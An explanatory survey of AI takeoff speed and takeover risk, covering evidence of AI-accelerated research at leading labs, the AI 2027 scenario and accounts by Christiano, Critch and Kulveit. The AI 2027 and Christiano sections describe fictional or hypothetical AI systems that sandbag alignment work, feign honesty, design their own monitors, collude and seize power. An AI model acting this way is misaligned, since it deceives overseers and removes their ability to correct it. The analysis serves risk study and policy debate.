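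Much depends on who inside the project can block its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise but proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to stop the project from training new models or granting wider permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff would also have a protected way to dissent, and the board would limit how far AI could speed up the project's own research. The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and no government has tried it. It would be weakest if the people seizing power also appointed the board.

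### Evidence from the leading companies

The strongest public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

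Much of the publishable evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

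Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make sustained acceleration the better explanation.

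Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. In August it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

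Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure today to perhaps 10.

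Anthropic staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12, which is close to Cotra's result but only weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the fact that people find such effects hard to judge. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same method gives an initial labour speed-up of only about 3.

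Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes in which AI did at least about three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The article also covers an interview published in late November, in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

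The two statements may both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. AI can do most of the typing without speeding up the whole process if researchers then have to wait for experiments or reviews. Kavukcuoglu also spoke some weeks after the report, and Google had released several models in the meantime. He gave no measured speed-up. The October finding is the better evidence, though it describes an earlier moment at one company.

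OpenAI has published a measure that is harder to tune to a test. **Log-perplexity**, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it for particular tasks, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common yardstick for developers who may need to slow down together. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

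Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 after that, about seven times as fast. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the second line covers less than a year, so a few unusual models could change it considerably. The scores also don't show what caused the faster decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Automated research would improve efficiency, but so would human researchers with a good idea. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

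### Will computing power hold it back?

The most serious objection to predictions of a fast takeoff is that ideas need testing. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as many chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. The figures below show how fast software research goes when only labour increases, with labour and compute weighted equally.

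| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the feedback loop soon stalls and further progress has to wait for more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the actual elasticity from leading AI companies' spending. Labour could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

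METR's result bears on this. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, software research is running at more than twice its old speed and the last row of the table cannot be right, though it still could be if the true figure is 1.4. Researchers can also get more out of their chips by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early and choosing better experiments. These methods help until the only experiments left have to be large.

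In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Forethought's Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Both figures depend on judgments about r and the limits of software. They are broadly in line with Lifland's estimate of a 60% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years.

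*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland, partly because new models could handle longer coding tasks than expected. Both forecasts came seven months before METR's assessment. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation from the assessment, with each speed-up contributing to the next, would give superintelligence within a year. That requires r to stay high and compute not to limit progress, and nobody outside the companies can yet measure either.

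### Gradual progress and large leads

Another objection is that even a fast takeoff might not produce a single winner. If capability grows continuously, other developers, governments and defenders will already be using many systems almost as good just before superintelligence arrives. A project trying to overpower everyone would then need a large share of the world's chips, money or weapons, and people would notice it gathering them.

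This is a good reason to doubt that an obscure laboratory could take over the world in a weekend, but it is a weaker objection to scenarios with a well-funded leader. In the example above, capability grows smoothly, and a six-month lead still becomes a factor of 64. Small groups have also taken power without a large share of the world's resources, by winning over or deceiving people who had them. A short gap, together with access to the leader's products or methods, protects the followers.

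The evidence from 2026 is mixed on that point. Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures both show faster progress in the same year, as one would expect if several developers were entering a takeoff together. But both companies keep stronger models in-house than they release, and outsiders cannot see how far apart those internal models are.

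## Two countries race: the AI 2027 scenario

A leader whose nearest rival is only months behind risks losing its lead if it stops to check its AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI catastrophe scenario, centers on that problem. Its two main competitors are fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in nine months, and the two governments sign a treaty only after superintelligence exists. The AI Futures Project published the scenario, which has two endings, in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

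### From automated coding to a two-month lead

OpenBrain uses its best AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speedup with a **progress multiplier**, which is how many times faster the company makes algorithmic progress than it would without AI. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

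| Date | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind by mid-2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 | Adapting the stolen Agent-2 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 | Building on Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
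| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | Two months behind |

Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights in less than two hours, using an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of them from each of about 25 servers. The theft narrows the gap, but DeepCent has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and advances at about half OpenBrain's pace. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August, American officials are planning for possible strikes on Chinese data centres, and they dismiss China's approaches about arms control.

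Agent-4 develops the wrong goals in training. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can check the answers, so the system learns to appear honest. From March onwards, OpenBrain's models also reason in long lists of numbers instead of English, which is more efficient but prevents researchers from reading their reasoning. *AI 2027* says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story becomes more hopeful.

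The warning signs are indirect. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when researchers add random noise to its network, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do the work badly. Detectors also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated work, but these detectors are known for false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that a real company would catch nothing.

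The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

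### The race ending

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 returns to its main task of designing a successor, Agent-5, which it secretly builds to serve its own interests. By November 2027, OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it, and it gives the committee whatever evidence will win the committee's trust. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears American power and misaligned AI, and offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees.

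December is probably the last month when people could have kept control. Agent-5 then gains power slowly and mostly within the rules, as an adviser that officials and generals come to rely on. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI argues the same about the US to leaders in Beijing. Both countries hand factories and weapons over to their AI systems.

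In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their systems with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to help both countries flourish. But the two existing systems are misaligned and have made a deal with each other, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. Its factories spread until people are in the way, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

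OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, five times as many experts as it had before. They take saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies cannot coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to interpret the internal workings of AI systems and has hidden this so that it can align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

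The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training it to make that reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see any plot it forms. It is also much weaker, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. Researchers use it to test many training methods, reading its reasoning each time to see which goals it has learned. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they intended and helps them check its successor.

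OpenBrain loses its lead because of all this, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. But the president has also used the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%.

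China again wants a mutual slowdown. Engineers on both sides think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they don't agree to slow down. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April. In July, DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House. The resulting treaty prevents a war, and in 2030 AI-assisted protesters overthrow the Chinese government. Countries then join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

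### What a few months of lead can buy

In both the race ending and the slowdown ending, China asks for a slowdown and does not get one, the two countries build up robot armies, and AI systems negotiate the final settlement. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and only about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. Humanity survives in the slowdown ending because researchers use those months to build an AI whose reasoning they can read, and because their new training method works. "AI 2027" acknowledges that the technical side of this ending is optimistic.

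In September, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. A government that believed this would be reluctant to give up such a lead on circumstantial evidence.

The size of the lead also limits how long OpenBrain can pause alone. If DeepCent kept moving at half OpenBrain's pace, it would need about four months to close a two-month lead. In the story, DeepCent catches up in about two, partly because OpenBrain has replaced its best model with a weaker one. After that, OpenBrain stays in the race only because it has taken over its American competitors' chips. The slowdown ending is therefore weak evidence that a leader can safely pause alone. If there had been no chips to take over, or if its rival had just as many, OpenBrain would have had to choose between running an AI it did not trust and falling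 behind.

### Ten to twenty people in control

The merger that rescues OpenBrain also gives one committee control of the world's most powerful AI. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back out of conscience or because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. It is also harder to hide a secret loyalty in the AI because people can read its reasoning.

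The committee makes two rules to protect its members from one another. The whole committee must approve changes to the AI's instructions, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI. Neither rule gives the public any control. The 2028 presidential election is mostly fair because enough members vote to give both parties the same help from the AI.

Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The slowdown ending leaves open whether power becomes irreversibly concentrated. Committee members who value democracy could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AI systems against Congress. But other members might decide to keep their power, out of ambition or fear that a more open system would expose past crimes. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the members to have settled this struggle among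 themselves by 2030, even if outsiders cannot tell who won.

### How the authors built the scenario

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present and asking at each step what would happen next. Once the story reached an ending, the draft was thrown away and the process began again. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For later milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next, then shortens that time to allow for help from AI. According to AI 2027, events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in the story, so the progress that AI makes during 2027 could take anything from about ten weeks to five years.

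*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Each exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 participants, who have included AI company researchers and congressional staff. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that play begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because later events are much harder to predict. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few end in a world war. The exercises may show how people would behave in a race, but not that a race is likely, because the players start in the middle of one.

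The race ending is closer to a prediction than the slowdown ending. The authors wrote it first, as what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for a more hopeful way out of the same situation. They do not recommend either ending.

The dates were also less firm than the title implies. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors started writing. By publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

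### Disputes over the timeline and the politics

Some of the sharpest disagreement came from FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that helped write the project's timeline forecast. It predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, citing research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model's mathematics. The model relied on METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. One version assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months in total, so the model predicts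 that AI will be able to handle infinitely long tasks by a definite date. The length of task AI can handle today has little effect on the forecast. Titotal considered the evidence for such a curve weak and found that a published graph did not match the model.

The authors accepted part of the criticism. They pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half in July 2025 and later corrected the graph, which had been far off. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the length of tasks AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph. By August 2026, the authors preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up companies' programmers, partly because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation, as the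 *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival account of the politics in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect institutions to limit what powerful AI may do and to take decades to adopt it, which would rule out handing armies and industries over to AI within months. The AI Futures Project replied that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in sensitive professions such as medicine. The two groups later published a list of points they agreed on, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree mainly about whether AI research can advance rapidly inside a company while the rest of the economy adapts slowly.

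Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the race ending gives the attacker powerful new tools while everyone else's defences barely improve. A world that can cure most diseases should also be better at stopping engineered ones. This objection is good if some defenders still have their own AI systems, but in the race ending they don't, because by 2030 Consensus-1 runs the factories and advises the governments that would have to organise a defence.

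The scenario might also encourage the race it describes, since readers could conclude that America's only choice is to win. The authors hope events prove them wrong. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they have since recommended a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

### The record up to late 2026

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable quantities had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as that AI agents would be useful but unreliable, were on track. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, and computing power and staff grew more slowly,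 the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the authors' timelines slightly again.

The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

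This revision relies heavily on evidence from one company, and if the low end of METR's range is right, real progress would probably be behind the scenario. But other evidence suggests that the doubters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than actually occurred over the previous 18 months. FutureSearch, which had found AI 2027 far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

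Events so far are mainly a test of the scenario's pace, because the theft of Agent-2, the switch to unreadable reasoning and the committee's vote are all set in 2027. But the assumption that one developer is well ahead already looks wrong. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, while early in 2026 AI Futures Project judged the gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind, and it questions whether the company could shut down Agent-4 so easily. With rivals that close, a committee overseeing only OpenBrain could not secure even two months for safety work.

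## Many developers and gradual progress

When several developers stay within a month or two of one another and capabilities grow over many years, none of them has much chance to overpower the rest. People could still lose control through ordinary competition, as AI spreads through companies and governments that each have good reasons to adopt it. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote the best-known accounts of how this could happen. These accounts all assume many developers and weak coordination, and which developer is ahead makes little difference in them.

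### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, begins his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) with the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A political campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win votes. That method is much less useful for helping voters decide whether a candidate would build the kind of society they want, because nobody can quickly score the answer. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of options and keeps the ones that score best, so it will probably improve persuasion faster than it improves people's judgment.

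Christiano expected companies, investors and governments to steer such systems with rough measures of what they want. These measures work at first. A company's AI raises profits by serving customers well, but later switches to manipulating them and capturing regulators because that is more profitable. Investors grow rich on paper, but when they spend the money to change something, their advisers merely persuade them that it has changed. A government's AI drafts laws that seem to solve problems, but eventually the laws only seem to work because they make the problems harder to see.

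For some time, people can correct these failures by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. As the economy becomes too complex for anyone to follow, people rely on AI to choose the measures too, and they then need a way to measure how well it does that. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, so there may be no moment when everyone recognises that people have lost control.

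Governments and companies already optimize for flawed measures. They still function partly because employees, journalists and voters notice the problems and object, so Christiano's argument depends on AI outwitting or replacing those people faster than it helps them. AI that gave honest advice would help them a great deal, but developers would face the same measurement problem in training it, because they would have to distinguish honest advice from advice that merely pleases people.

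### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's essay also describes a more violent ending. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing its graders is a good way to get influence. Tests for trustworthiness then favour the systems that are best at seeming trustworthy. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it may learn roughly the right goal before it can plan well enough for influence-seeking to work. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

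For years these systems do useful work and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive reform. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts the economy. A few systems stop behaving as intended, which pushes others into conditions their training did not cover, and the failures spread until people cannot recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

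Each system can make Bostrom's treacherous turn without conspiring with the others, and they all have the same reason to do so once people can no longer correct them. Having many developers gives little protection against this unless their systems fail in different ways and at different times.

In 2019 Christiano thought failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by one powerful system, although he wrote that a fast enough takeoff would move the same problems inside a single laboratory. His recent warnings are closer to that faster case. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put it at about a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers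 slow down, and said the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. The figures are personal judgments, and they depend on AI research speeding up much more than his 2019 story required.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI is the cause. The main one begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't do the same start to lose business. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities can deal with one another faster than with anyone else. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous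 retirement packages, and together the companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with no records to follow. Competition law gives governments no grounds to act, because it is based on harm to consumers, and goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

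Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either relax their rules or decline economically. Every version ends the same way, because companies compete to produce more, and that competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Similarly, correcting or closing one AI company would send its customers to a competitor.

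The process can also run quickly. In Critch's "flash economy", automated organisations that earn commission by arranging business deals are working with almost every major company within 150 days. They give away houses, which makes them popular and hard to oppose. Three of them eventually divide the Earth among themselves to avoid fighting one another. In another story, two countries set up AI systems to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with total destruction. A malfunction then starts a war. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't prevent it, because they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

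One objection to the production web is that competition alone does not explain why the companies destroy the air and water. An aligned company would also automate everything and trade at full speed, but its shareholders would still want both. Part of the explanation is that Critch's companies are not aligned. Their real objectives come from training that rewarded profitable habits, and nobody can read those objectives. Pollution is another part, because a company can serve its own shareholders well while harming everyone else. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each system better goals. If aligned systems turn out to cost no more than misaligned ones, the scenario becomes much less likely, though companies would still harm outsiders.

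### When economies and states stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The paper argues that these systems' dependence on people to run them matters more, though it is less visible. AI that does people's work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence.

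In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what most people want. Early experience could be misleading, because in one simplified model wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

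States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it does not need their productivity. Rulers are also limited by the possibility that police and soldiers will disobey, and automating those jobs would remove that limit. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroys the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. This does not apply to an ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves.

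Using one of these systems to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, this replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. At best, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of economic activity. At worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. This could all happen even if every AI did what its user asked, so aligning individual AIs is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

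The political half of the argument is less certain than the economic half. Oil wealth has helped some governments ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Citizens could likewise write protections into law while they still have votes, savings and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such efforts, because companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't. The argument therefore depends heavily on coordination failing in many countries for a long time.

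*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for combining gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination needs more defence than it usually gets. AI development depends on chip factories, power grids and a working legal system, and widespread poverty or unrest could disrupt all of them long before people had lost all influence.

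### Why several developers might be safer

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might do reasonably well even with few aligned systems, much as small countries gain influence by joining coalitions. Even if two rival systems were each too strong for people to resist, human support could still decide which of them wins.

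Competition can also help correct mistakes. If one developer's training method gives an AI the wrong goals, systems that other developers trained differently may help find the fault. An AI has less opportunity to cover for another AI whose design and training are unrelated to its own. Having several companies also keeps power from concentrating in one project, which was Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for opposing a merger.

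To see when several systems would survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare how long the leading system needs to prepare an attack on its rivals with how long a rival needs to catch up and defend itself. One system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind, the rival's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack. Allowing for some uncertainty in each figure, the chance of a single winner is then only about 0.3%. If the rival is 60 days behind, the attack almost certainly comes first. The length of the takeoff does not affect these results if it is the same for both systems. Pace can still matter, because the wider capability gap in a fast takeoff could make an attack quicker to prepare.

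Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several superintelligences, but they also give reasons to expect only one. They tentatively think attacks will take less time than defences, and less time than the lag between the first superintelligence and the next. For example, if a program has 100 equally obvious security flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the attacker's flaw will still be open 99 times out of 100. Defenders do better as both sides put in more resources. Once the defender has found 90 of the flaws, a flaw the attacker finds at random will still be open only one time in ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AI systems, and that if such conflicts were likely enough, a single superintelligence might be the better gamble.

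### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the world will reach a contest between superintelligences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that even if AI methods improved overnight, it would take years or decades for companies to build products with them and for people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until their owners had redesigned buildings, jobs and management around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

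Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in testing. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases early. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same process to catch misaligned AI, because an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think better AI will also help detect it.

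Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means making shocks less likely to do damage and limiting the damage when they do. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so the better defences against phishing are email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, the better defence is to check who buys dangerous materials. They also recommend incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and AI tools for defenders.

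They oppose **nonproliferation**, attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. The knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Nonproliferation could also leave many companies relying on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

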